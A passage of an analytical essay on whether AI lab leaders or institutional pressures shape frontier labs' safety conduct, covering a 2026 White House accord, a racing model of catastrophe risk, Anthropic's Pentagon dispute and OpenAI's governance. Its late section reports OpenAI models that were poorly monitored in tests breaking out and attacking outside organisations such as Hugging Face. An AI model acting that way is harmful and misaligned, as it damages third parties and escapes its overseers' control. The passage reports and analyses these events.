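Zuckerberg's authorship doesn't rule out institutional pressure. DiMaggio and Powell counted society's expectations as a source of coercion, and Zuckerberg said that the accord was meant to assure Americans that they could trust the technology. A company that expects regulation may also propose mild rules to head off stricter ones. On that reading, the pressure was real, but Zuckerberg chose the form of the response. A leader who feared AI more might have drafted a stricter accord, which perhaps would have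 drawn fewer signatures.

### A pledge that costs little

The signatures are weak evidence for either theory because signing required little of the companies. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already taking some of these measures, or had promised to. A leader who worries about catastrophe would sign because the accord might help a little, but so would a leader who doesn't, because signing pleases the president and hardly constrains the company.

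Suppose the probability that all six would sign was 80 percent if they acted on their own convictions and 90 percent if they were giving in to outside pressure. Their signatures would then raise the odds that they were giving in to pressure by only an eighth. A promise to stop training whenever an auditor objected would have been more informative, because leaders who think the danger is exaggerated would probably have refused to make it unless someone pressed them hard.

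Complying took more work for some labs than for others, however. Anthropic already had a procedure for outside review of its risk reports, while xAI's framework lacked a third of the elements on METR's list. If the accord makes the labs more alike, xAI should change more than Anthropic. Equal changes at both would show that they had complied without becoming more alike.

### Deadlines for auditors and boards

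Trump announced the task force, which he called the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October. The director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission were to lead it (Ruberry (2026), *Trump unveils AI task force*). It had adopted its charter by mid-October (Gold (2026), *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). Having an intelligence chief and a consumer protection regulator in charge makes the voluntary accord look somewhat less voluntary.

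Officials met the six companies on 3 December and agreed on the first dates. Stan (2026) lists these dates in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own safety monitoring team, engage an outside auditor, and say how and when it will introduce technical controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for those controls, and try to convene independent board members to check that it is keeping to the accord |

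All six companies, including SpaceX on behalf of xAI, accepted the same list. The wording is loosest for the board committee. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the companies "will aim" to convene it by the deadline. The auditors' findings have no due date, so a company could hire an auditor in December and still have no completed audit a year later.

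The companies could end up with six separate sets of minimum standards or a single shared one. They had agreed in September to develop standards together, and a shared set would be a step towards the kind of professional norms DiMaggio and Powell described. Six private sets that happened to satisfy the White House would be much weaker evidence of convergence.

If all six companies hire an auditor by the deadline, there will be no variation on that measure for a CEO effect to explain. Measuring only whether they hired one would be like counting share buyback announcements without checking how many shares companies bought. Better measures would be whether the auditor can examine unreleased models, whether it can publish its findings, and whether the company delays anything as a result.

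Upper echelons theory predicts that these details will follow the leaders' convictions, so Anthropic will give its auditor more access than Meta will. Institutional isomorphism predicts that the companies will hire similar auditors on similar terms. Researchers would have to account for what each lab did before the accord, since Anthropic's earlier arrangements could produce a difference in 2027 even if Amodei made no new decision.

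In Westphal and Zajac's buyback study, decoupling was more common where the chief executive had more power over the board. Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, so a committee of Meta's directors may find it hard to overrule him, even if its members are formally independent. If the same pattern holds here, the fourth layer should have the least effect at companies whose founders control the board.

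### The race that the accord leaves alone

Competition could keep the labs alike in the way that matters most for risk, regardless of who leads them or what they sign. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, examines this possibility with a mathematical model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) and applies the model to the accord.

The model has three identical labs. Each chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. Safety research gets a fixed 5 percent, and the rest serves customers. The race begins with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the future value of all three. If there is no catastrophe, each lab can win a commercial prize worth half of the industry's total value, and a lab that finishes a year before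 a rival has 2.5 times the rival's odds of winning.

Arriving a month earlier raises a lab's expected payoff by 0.25 percent because the money comes sooner, and by another 2.5 percent because the lab is more likely to win the prize. The lab counts only a third of the danger its speed adds, since the other two labs bear the rest. It will therefore accept a month's delay only if the delay lowers the cumulative hazard, a running total of the monthly risk, by at least 3 × 2.75, or 8.25 percentage points. If a rule slowed all three labs equally, each lab's chance of the prize would stay the same and the whole danger would count, so a reduction of 0.25 points would justify the delay.

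| Situation | Computing power spent on capability research (%) | Probability of catastrophe (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50 | 75 |
| Three labs race, with 25% spent on safety | 75 | 54 |
| One lab slows down and the others respond | 0.06 at one lab, 35 at the others | 57 |
| Each lab counts all of the danger it adds | 3.1 | 33 |
| Speed does not affect who wins the prize | 0.33 | 12 |
| One rule for all three labs | 0.06 | 6 |

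The figures in the first row are assumptions. Gan took the 75 percent risk from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing labs spend half of their computing power on research, and chose the value of a head start to match. If the assumed risk is 25 percent instead, a common rule still lowers it to about 4 percent, but the contest for the prize explains less than half of the difference, averaged over the two orders of removing the causes. The direction of these results is more believable than their size.

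The accord is closest to the second row, because its audits could make labs put more effort into safety but do not limit their speed. Even if the audits led every lab to devote five times as much of its computing power to safety, which the accord does not require, the risk would fall only to 54 percent, because safer development makes speed less risky and the labs race faster. Similarly, making safety research 25 percent more productive would cut the risk from 75 to 63 percent if the labs kept the same pace, but they speed up and it falls only to 66 percent. The extra speed offsets about a quarter of the reduction.

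A fall from 75 to 54 percent would still be a very large benefit, if audits could achieve it. The model may also separate safety from speed too sharply, since an auditor who finds a serious problem could delay a release. The day before the signing, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new AI model over safety concerns. How often audits cause similar delays will depend on whether companies let auditors' findings hold up a release.

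All the labs in the model have the same goals, so it can't test whether leaders matter. But the fourth row can also represent three leaders who care as much about the harm their own lab might do to the other two as about the harm to itself. The risk would then fall from 75 to 33 percent, without any rule and with the prize still on offer. If only one such leader held their lab to 5 percent, the risk would fall only to 65 percent, because the rival labs would slow down very little. Leaders' convictions could therefore have a large effect if all of them shared those convictions, but replacing any one leader would change little.

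The model could also explain why Amodei, who wants the industry to slow down, signed an accord that does not mention speed. In the model, labs would not keep a voluntary promise to slow down, since each would gain by breaking it. There are simpler explanations too. Trump had promised the same day never to "stifle" the technology, and an agreement between rivals to slow development might have broken competition law.

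## Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms

In early 2026 the American Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, made much the same demand of four frontier labs. It was a powerful customer, and it wanted to use their models for any lawful purpose. xAI, OpenAI and Google agreed, with different limits attached. Anthropic refused, and the government punished it. Because refusing brought a penalty and signing the White House accord did not, the refusal is better evidence of what a lab or its leader cares about.

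### From contract to courtroom

In July 2025 each of the four labs won a contract worth up to $200 million from the Pentagon's AI office, as CDAO (2025) announced. But until February 2026 Claude was the only model on the military's classified systems, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). Anthropic's terms for military users had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which the model itself would pick targets and attack them.

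The dispute over those two limits is unusually well documented because it went to court. Most of the dates up to August come from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | The Pentagon asks Anthropic to drop all its usage limits; Anthropic drops most but keeps two |
| 9 January 2026 | Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, orders an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract |
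| 23 February | News breaks that xAI has accepted this standard for classified work |
| 24 February | Hegseth gives Anthropic three days to accept it |
| 26 February | Amodei refuses in public |
| 27 February | President Trump orders every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products; OpenAI reaches its own agreement |
| 3 March | Hegseth formally designates Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two different laws |
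| 26 March | A California judge suspends Trump's ban and one of the designations |
| April | Google signs a classified agreement |
| 27 August | The California judge rules that the government retaliated unlawfully |
| 25 September | An appeals court in Washington upholds the other designation, 2–1 |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |

At the meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that many other suppliers had never raised them. He threatened that if Anthropic did not give in, he would either label it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of military work, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, pointed out that the first threat implied that Claude was a danger to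 national security, while the second implied that it was essential.

Amodei defended the two limits on different grounds. He objected to mass surveillance on principle. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. His objection to autonomous weapons was mostly practical. He thought they might one day be critical for defence, but that current models were too unreliable to control them.

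The two courts reached opposite results partly because they applied different laws. The law in the California case covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a system, while the law in the Washington case covers manipulation by "any person". The Washington judges accepted that Anthropic meant well, but the majority held that the law doesn't require a bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

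The courts also disagreed about why the government had acted. Rita Lin, the California judge, found that the government wanted to make an example of Anthropic for criticising it in public. The majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) found that the government had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term. The majority also cited a dispute over whether Claude's terms allowed its use in a military operation abroad, which had left the Pentagon unsure that Claude would work when needed. Lin had noted that Amodei told the Pentagon before the penalties that Anthropic did not object to that use.

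If Lin is right, much of the harm to Anthropic came from arguing in public, and a lab that refused quietly might have lost little more than its contract. A message from Emil Michael, the under secretary handling the talks, supports her view. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, he sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

Anthropic argues in its petition for a rehearing that the September ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not ruled on the petition by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably take the case.

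### What the other labs signed

| Lab | Permitted use | Limits | Control over the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | "All lawful use" | None made public | Not made public |
| OpenAI | All lawful purposes | No deliberate surveillance of Americans; no independent control of autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires a human | OpenAI runs its own safety filters, in the cloud only, with its own cleared staff involved |
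| Google | "Any lawful government purpose" | "Should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight | Google helps to adjust the filters when the government asks |
| Anthropic (no agreement) | Most military uses | No mass surveillance of Americans; no fully autonomous weapons | None once the Pentagon has installed the model |

OpenAI believes it got a better deal than Anthropic ever had. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists Anthropic's two red lines and adds a third, a ban on high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. OpenAI argues that it can enforce these limits because it runs the filters itself and because a fully autonomous weapon would need a copy of the model on board, which a cloud service does not provide. The argument is partly convincing because Anthropic's limits existed only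 in its contracts, and Anthropic could neither see nor stop what the Pentagon did with Claude.

But OpenAI's first version left a gap on surveillance. It tied the limit to existing law, which allows the government to buy personal data, and some of the legal and policy experts Fortune (2026) consulted questioned whether that was enough. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Altman went back to the Pentagon after a public backlash. On 2 March OpenAI announced new wording that covers purchased data, the example Amodei had given four days earlier.

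OpenAI's new wording forbids only "deliberate" tracking of Americans. It does not address another concern Anthropic raised in its emails to the Pentagon, that Claude might end up "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended". The weapons clause has a similar weakness, since it applies only where law or policy already requires human control. OpenAI replies that the contract refers to the rules as they stood when it signed, so the Pentagon cannot loosen the limit by changing them.

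Such claims are difficult to check. A contract document that The Intercept (2026) obtained through a lawsuit shows that the Pentagon wanted a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says this was an early draft and that it rejected the language, but The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and none of those it received is marked as a draft.

Google's limits look weaker. The Next Web quotes contract wording that the system "is not intended for" the two uses, which describes a purpose more than it forbids anything. Google also has no right to "control or veto" lawful government decisions, according to 9to5Google. Google said it remained committed to a "private and public sector consensus" against domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight.

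So at least three of the four labs say they hold nearly the same principles, as institutional isomorphism would predict. Their contracts differ mainly over who decides whether a particular use breaks those principles.

Hegseth's January order applied to every AI contract, so all the companies faced the same demand, but the Pentagon may not have offered them the same terms. It asked Anthropic to give up limits already in force on a model the Pentagon was using, while OpenAI was negotiating its first classified deployment. Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that the Pentagon's last offer included legal language that would let the Pentagon disregard the safeguards "at will". OpenAI wrote that it did not know why Anthropic could not reach the same deal, and that it had asked the Pentagon to offer OpenAI's terms to every lab. The Intercept (2026) obtained more than 400 pages of contract papers covering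 all four companies, but many are heavily redacted. Without both final drafts, outsiders cannot tell whether Amodei refused the terms Altman accepted or the Pentagon offered Altman better ones.

### Amodei's values and the other possible causes

Upper echelons theory would attribute Anthropic's refusal to Amodei's beliefs. He exchanged emails with Michael about the terms from December to March, and he signed the refusal, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. In January, before the ultimatum, he had published an essay calling for "bright red lines" on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The talks were already under way, so the essay could have been partly a bargaining move. But he did not invent the two limits for the negotiations, because Anthropic's military terms had contained both from the start.

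The contrast with Altman fits interpretation, the last step of Hambrick and Mason's filter. Both men said they opposed mass surveillance of Americans, but their companies interpreted the phrase "any lawful use" differently. OpenAI saw it as a safeguard, reassured that the Pentagon considered such surveillance illegal and was not planning it. Amodei thought the law had not caught up with AI, so he worried that the phrase left a loophole.

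Musk fits the theory less well. He had warned about AI for longer than either of them, yet his company was the first to accept the Pentagon's standard for classified work. His politics or his other government business could explain this. But if a different trait can explain each leader's decision afterward, the theory has not predicted much.

Other features of Anthropic might explain its refusal just as well.

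One explanation is that Anthropic could afford to lose the contract, which was worth at most $200 million over two years, or $100 million a year. Amodei says the company had already given up several hundred million dollars by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. But Hegseth's threat made refusing more expensive. Anthropic later told the California court that the full penalties could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least twenty times the yearly value of the contract. It may have doubted that the government would carry out the threat or that the courts would allow it. If it saw a one-in-ten chance of losing $3 billion, the expected cost was $300 million, which is painful but bearable. Low dependence on the contract therefore explains why Anthropic could turn it down better than it explains why the company held out against the threat. It also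 doesn't explain why OpenAI, whose contract had the same ceiling, chose differently.

Employees may also have influenced Anthropic's decision. Staff at the other labs shared its concerns, and some employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting it in court, but they did not get their way at their own companies. In 2018, a staff revolt led Google to abandon Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage. When close to 600 employees objected to the classified deal in 2026, Google's leaders went ahead anyway (Fortune, 2026). Employees could plausibly have had more power at Anthropic, which is much smaller and attracts people who care about safety, but there is little direct evidence of what its staff demanded or what they would have done if Amodei had signed.

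Anthropic also had a reputation for caution to protect. The backlash against OpenAI shows that a lab could lose public trust by agreeing to the Pentagon's terms. But refusing hurt Anthropic's reputation with others. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), more than a hundred business customers contacted the company in alarm about the penalties, and Anthropic said the designation had hurt its standing ahead of a planned stock market listing. A leader thinking only of reputation could therefore have either accepted or refused the terms.

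The last possible explanation for the refusal is Anthropic's legal form. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh a public purpose against profit. In court it argued that dropping the limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". But OpenAI's business has also been a public benefit corporation since October 2025, and it signed an agreement with the Pentagon. The legal form makes a refusal easier to defend to shareholders but does not require one.

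OpenAI is the most useful comparison because it resembles Anthropic in its focus on frontier AI, its legal form, the size of its contract and its declared red lines. The comparison is evidence that money and legal form do not fully explain Anthropic's refusal. It does not separate Amodei's convictions from those of his employees, many of whom chose Anthropic for the same reasons he founded it.

### Refusal within institutional theory

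Institutional theory allows for organisations that resist pressure. Christine Oliver, a management scholar, argued in *Strategic Responses to Institutional Processes* (1991) that earlier institutional theorists had paid too little attention to resistance. She described five responses to pressure, and the labs used all of them.

| Response | What the organisation does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiescence | Complies, or copies others that do | xAI accepts "all lawful use" |
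| Compromise | Bargains, or meets part of the demand | OpenAI negotiates limits; Anthropic drops most of its own |
| Avoidance | Hides its non-compliance, or leaves the activity | Google withdraws from a drone contest |
| Defiance | Ignores or openly contests the demand | Anthropic refuses and sues |
| Manipulation | Tries to change the demand or those making it | OpenAI asks the Pentagon to offer its terms to every lab |

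In February, Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, Tom's Hardware reports. The withdrawal became public only in April, when Google signed the classified agreement. Google therefore turned down one military project and accepted another within about two months, under the same chief executive. Nobody has reported a penalty for the withdrawal, but leaving a voluntary contest is a much milder step than rejecting a customer's standard terms.

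Oliver predicted that organisations are more likely to resist when they depend little on whoever is pressuring them, when other groups want the opposite, when the demand conflicts with their goals, when no law compels them and when few others have complied. Nearly all of these conditions applied to Anthropic on 26 February. The contract was small, and the Pentagon depended on Anthropic because it had only just found a second supplier for its classified systems. "Any lawful use" was a purchasing policy, not a law, and xAI was the only rival known to have accepted it for classified work. By the time Google signed in April, two rivals had agreed and everyone knew what the consequences of refusing could be. Oliver's conditions can explain much of the pattern without reference to personality.

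Oliver's conditions explain the final days before the deadline less well. Hegseth's threat made all of Anthropic's business with the government and its contractors depend on its answer, which should have pushed it towards compliance, but it still refused. The condition that best separates Anthropic from OpenAI is probably the conflict between the Pentagon's terms and the organisation's goals. But in a company run by its founder, those goals are largely the founder's, so on this point Oliver's theory and upper echelons theory give the same explanation in different words.

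### Whether the penalty made other labs comply

The timing only partly fits the prediction that a public punishment would frighten the other labs into agreement. xAI had accepted the Pentagon's standard four days before the penalty, although the threats against Anthropic were already public. OpenAI reached its agreement on the day of the ban and said it did so partly to "de-escalate things" between the Pentagon and the labs. The agreement's limits became stricter over the following days because of public criticism.

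Google is the best candidate, since it signed about two months after the penalty and kept less control than OpenAI had. But Google was already supplying AI to the Pentagon. According to the newsletter Memorandum, it was the first provider on the military's GenAI.mil platform in December 2025, and the classified deal extended that relationship. Other companies, including Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia but not Anthropic, have also agreed to supply the military, according to PrivacySavvy's *Pentagon Signs AI Deals With Google, Amazon, and OpenAI Raising Privacy Fears*. These companies may simply have wanted the business.

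The courts had also softened the penalty before Google signed. Lin's order of 26 March suspended the government-wide ban, but the other designation stayed in force while the appeals court considered it. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court's view that Anthropic faced a "relatively contained risk of financial harm".

There is better evidence that the penalty frightened government contractors in general. Trade associations told the California court that their members feared similar treatment without any prior findings or process. In her dissent from the September ruling, Judge Karen Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests a different effect, that contractors may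 become more careful about making disputes public. Labs might then keep refusing some requests but do so privately, as Google did with the drone contest, which would make the field look more compliant from outside than it was.

### What one refusal shows about leaders

If leaders' convictions had no influence and each of the four labs independently had a one in four chance of refusing, the chance of exactly one refusal would be 4 × 0.25 × 0.75³, or about 42 percent. A single refusal is therefore unsurprising. Which lab refused is more informative, because under the same assumptions there was a one in four chance that the single refusal would come from Amodei's company. If convictions decided the matter and his were certain to produce the refusal, the case would quadruple the odds in favour of that explanation.

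Four is an upper limit, because someone choosing the most worried leader in advance might have picked Musk. The calculation also supports explanations based on anything else that sets Anthropic apart, including its staff and its early lead in classified work, as much as it supports one based on its chief executive.

The refusal counts against a strong version of institutional isomorphism, in which a sufficiently powerful customer makes every supplier behave alike. But the customer may have been less powerful than it looked. In April, with the Washington designation still in force, White House officials were discussing cooperation with Amodei on Mythos, a new Anthropic model, and news reports said that the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use it. If Amodei had good reason to think the government would still need Anthropic, refusing took less conviction than it seems.

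Records of the discussions inside Anthropic during the last week of February would be the most useful evidence. If Amodei overruled co-founders and senior staff who were ready to sign, the case for his personal influence would be strong. If they would all have refused, replacing him that week would probably have changed little beyond the wording of the statement.

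## The removal and return of OpenAI's chief executive

In November 2023 OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive, and he returned within five days. Much of what happened inside the company became public only later. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued over its conversion to a for-profit business, and lawyers in the case questioned several of the main participants under oath.

### Five days in November

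At the time, the board of a non-profit controlled everything OpenAI did. Its six members were Altman, the chairman Greg Brockman, the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, who held no shares in the company. On 17 November Sutskever and the independent directors removed Altman. OpenAI (2023) announced that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples.

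Sutskever had collected examples of Altman's conduct in a 52-page memo for the independent directors. In it, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another, according to the October 2025 *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*. He had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but it was not feasible until several directors had left and Altman's friends no longer had an obvious majority on the board.

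Much of the evidence was second-hand. Most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and Sutskever did not check her accounts with the other people involved. One section accused Altman of lying to Murati about a colleague's opinion on the Deployment Safety Board, which OpenAI shared with Microsoft. Sutskever later admitted that he had not known whether Altman supported or opposed sending the model in question, GPT-4 Turbo, to that board. He called the removal process "rushed" and blamed the directors' inexperience.

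| Date (2023) | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 November | The board removes Altman and makes Murati interim chief executive; Brockman loses the chair and resigns |
| 18–19 November | The directors briefly discuss a merger with Anthropic |
| 19 November | Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming company Twitch, replaces Murati |
| 20 November | Microsoft offers jobs to Altman, Brockman and their colleagues; more than 700 of about 770 employees sign a letter saying they may leave for Microsoft unless Altman returns and the board resigns |
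| 21–22 November | Altman and the board agree on his return as chief executive, under a new board |

The new board consisted of Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, as chairman; the economist Larry Summers; and D'Angelo, the only director who stayed on. Altman did not regain his board seat until March 2024, after a law firm had investigated the removal for the new board. The firm concluded that the old board had lost trust in Altman and had not acted out of concern about the safety of OpenAI's products or the pace of its research.

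### Why the board gave way

No law required the directors to reverse their decision, but neither of the chief executives they appointed would defend it. *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In* recounts that Murati campaigned for Altman's return and that Shear threatened to resign unless the board showed him evidence of wrongdoing.

OpenAI's executives told the board that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. In Sutskever's account, Toner answered that letting it be destroyed would be consistent with the mission. Sutskever disagreed. Republic World's *OpenAI Showdown* reports that he publicly regretted his part in the removal and voted to reinstate Altman because he feared the company would collapse. At the trial in May 2026, he also stressed OpenAI's need for money: "If there's no funding, there is no big computer" (quoted in *Ilya Sutskever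 Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*).

Toner put more weight on Microsoft's offer to hire everyone. She testified that it "changed the calculus for us" about how to pursue the non-profit's mission, according to California Insider's *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership With OpenAI*. Employees who resigned might otherwise have scattered, but the offer meant that most of the lab could have moved to Microsoft together, where the non-profit would have had no say over its work.

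Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, denied demanding that the board reinstate Altman but acknowledged offering up to $29 billion to bring Altman and others to Microsoft (Atkins, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman*). That would have been about $38 million for each of OpenAI's 770 employees, presumably in large part to replace the shares they would have given up. Nadella also wanted to stop Altman and Brockman from starting a rival or joining Google or xAI, according to Courthouse News.

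Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board and no vote on who ran the company. Its influence came from its money, its computing power and its willingness to hire OpenAI's staff.

### Loyalty to Altman or to the company's course

Staff and investors may have been attached to Altman himself, in which case the choice of leader mattered a great deal. Or they may have been defending rapid growth, new investment and valuable shares, and would have forced any successor to follow much the same course.

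Employees had reasons other than loyalty to Altman to sign the letter, so the number of signatures doesn't show how many were loyal to him. Suppose that 200 of the 770 employees would sign out of loyalty. Another 540 don't mind who leads the company, but would sign once more than 150 colleagues had, because a lab that lost that many people would be worth little. The last 30 would never sign. The letter would end up with 740 signatures, although only about a quarter of the staff signed out of loyalty. OpenAI's employees also had money at stake, since the removal endangered a planned sale of their shares that valued the company at about $86 billion.

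Murati and Sutskever are more informative than the total, because both had complained about Altman but ended up supporting his return. Murati testified that Altman was "creating chaos" and sometimes deceived her, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Neither can have supported his return mainly out of admiration for how he managed people. Sutskever wanted to save the company, and Murati may have had the same reason. But OpenAI was in danger only because so many others were ready to follow Altman out, and a wish to save the company doesn't explain why they were ready to leave.

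Murati's appointment also came closest to testing whether staff would accept a different leader who kept the company on the same course. She already led research, products and safety, so employees who cared only about continuity could have rallied behind her. They did not, which is some evidence that Altman himself mattered. The evidence is weak because she also wanted him back, and nobody had to choose between them.

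Later departures suggest that OpenAI could survive the loss of other senior people. Sutskever left in May 2024 and Murati in September 2024. No mass exit followed either departure, and the company raised $6.6 billion about a week after Murati announced hers. However, neither was the person investors mainly dealt with.

Some observations would distinguish the two explanations much better:

| Observation | If Altman himself mattered | If capital, staff and suppliers set the course |
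|---|---|---|
| A willing successor keeps all of Altman's plans | Many employees still leave | Most stay |
| Altman slows growth and cancels the share sale | Most employees stay with him | Many leave, and investors look for a new leader |
| A successor with different convictions takes over | The company's conduct changes and stays changed | It returns to the old course within a year or two |

The merger talks came closest to the case in the last row, since Anthropic's leaders would have taken over the combined company. Sutskever testified that he was very unhappy with the idea and that the other directors were much more supportive, Toner most of all. Anthropic raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost immediately. Even if the companies had merged, much of OpenAI's staff might have been at Microsoft by the time Dario Amodei arrived.

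An executive can also be hard to replace without his outlook shaping the company in the way upper echelons theory describes. Altman may have been indispensable because he was unusually good at getting investors and employees what they already wanted. If so, their support would have lasted only as long as he kept doing it, and he might have been safe from his board but not free to change the company's direction.

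### Changes under the same leader since 2023

Altman has stayed in charge while OpenAI's board, corporate form and safety teams have changed. Researchers cannot estimate a CEO effect from a company with only one leader, but the timing of its decisions can show whether they followed his stated views, the actions of rival companies or the need for money.

| Date | Change at OpenAI | Altman's public position | Likely outside cause |
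|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Disbands its team for controlling superintelligent AI, less than a year after promising it a fifth of the computing power it then had | Had signed the 2023 extinction statement | Products competed for the same computers; the team's two leaders had just left |
| August 2025 | Releases its first language models with downloadable weights since 2019 | Said in January 2025 that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" on this | The success of the Chinese lab DeepSeek that month |
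| October 2025 | Turns its business into a public benefit corporation and removes the cap on investors' returns | Supported the change | Investors' terms |
| February 2026 | Begins to show advertisements in ChatGPT | Had called advertising a "last resort" in 2024 | Need for revenue |
| September 2026 | Cancels the release of one model and pauses the training of its most advanced one | Said that OpenAI would postpone its stock market listing for safety reasons | Break-ins by its own agents, and the publicity that followed |

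OpenAI's need for money is most clearly linked to its change of corporate form. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that compares labs' safety practices, records that OpenAI's leaders called the restructuring necessary to secure more investment. SoftBank, the main backer of a funding round of up to $40 billion, could cut its contribution if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of 2025. In December 2024 OpenAI planned to release the business from the non-profit's control, but it dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after outside pressure. Critics had asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene. Coercive legal pressure thus limited a change that investors had prompted.

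Advertising is the best example of OpenAI acting against its leader's earlier statement. Altman had called it a last resort and never ruled it out, but someone forecasting from his stated preference alone would have expected it later or not at all.

Altman's statement about downloadable models did come before the policy, by about six months. But he made it less than two weeks after DeepSeek, a rival, released a strong model that anyone could download. That release probably prompted both the statement and the policy, although the order alone would suggest that a leader's belief shaped the policy. OpenAI also added the clause about less careful competitors to its safety framework during those six months.

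Altman's public position on regulation changed as well. In May 2023 he urged a Senate committee to support licensing for the most powerful models. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. He may sincerely have changed his mind, but his 2023 views would have been a poor guide to what OpenAI wanted in 2025.

The need for money is partly the result of a leader's choices, though. A leader with smaller ambitions would have needed fewer computers and therefore less investment. Altman may have shaped OpenAI mostly by choosing a scale that made later concessions to investors hard to avoid. But Amodei, who worries more openly about the speed of AI development, has also taken on enormous computing bills, which weakens this defence of upper echelons theory.

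### The warnings that executives set aside

On 29 September 2026 the New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had warned top executives months before the company's models broke into other organisations' systems. The employees feared that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible to release the models on time. The employees said OpenAI added no safeguards in response (Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), carrying the Times report).

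In their reply, the executives pointed to the release schedule, but competition, promises to investors or the leader's own impatience could each shape a schedule. Joshua Saxe of the security company Abundant Security said OpenAI's security was what one would expect from a lab that had grown very fast and cared more about beating competitors than protecting itself. That is an outsider's opinion, and the reported emails do not mention a rival.

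Altman's own role is also unclear. Employees told the Times that Brockman and the security chief, Dane Stuckey, made many of the daily security decisions and that Altman was not closely involved, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026). Delegating security may reflect what he considers important. It also fits Hambrick and Mason's expectation that the characteristics of the whole top team predict a company's choices better than those of the chief executive alone.

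The removal of the old board does not seem to have caused the problem. Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) reports that some employees had raised concerns about security practices before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. The complaints therefore began under directors who later dismissed Altman, and continued under a board that was not created to challenge him.

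*消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026) reports that other labs, including Google, Meta and Anthropic, had similar failures under different leaders. OpenAI had the most worrying incidents. Shared pressure to develop models quickly could explain why all four labs had such incidents, and something particular to OpenAI could explain why it had more, although it may just have looked harder for them or disclosed more. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee and critic of OpenAI's approach to safety, took roughly the same position, blaming poor safety controls and careless training at OpenAI but adding that its competitors were not much better.

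OpenAI's response in September is the best evidence that it could slow down. It paused the training of its most advanced model and said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Altman said the company would delay its listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", as Basu reported. These steps matched his words and had a real cost. But they came after the break-ins had caused an international debate, when any chief executive would have found it hard to carry on as before.

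The delay may have hurt OpenAI less than it appeared to. The company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, so it could raise that much by selling roughly 2 percent of itself. A successor model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was also in use by early December. If OpenAI had held back a model while a rival released a better one and investors refused to fund it, its restraint would have been much stronger evidence of Altman's convictions.

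### Who could remove each lab's leader

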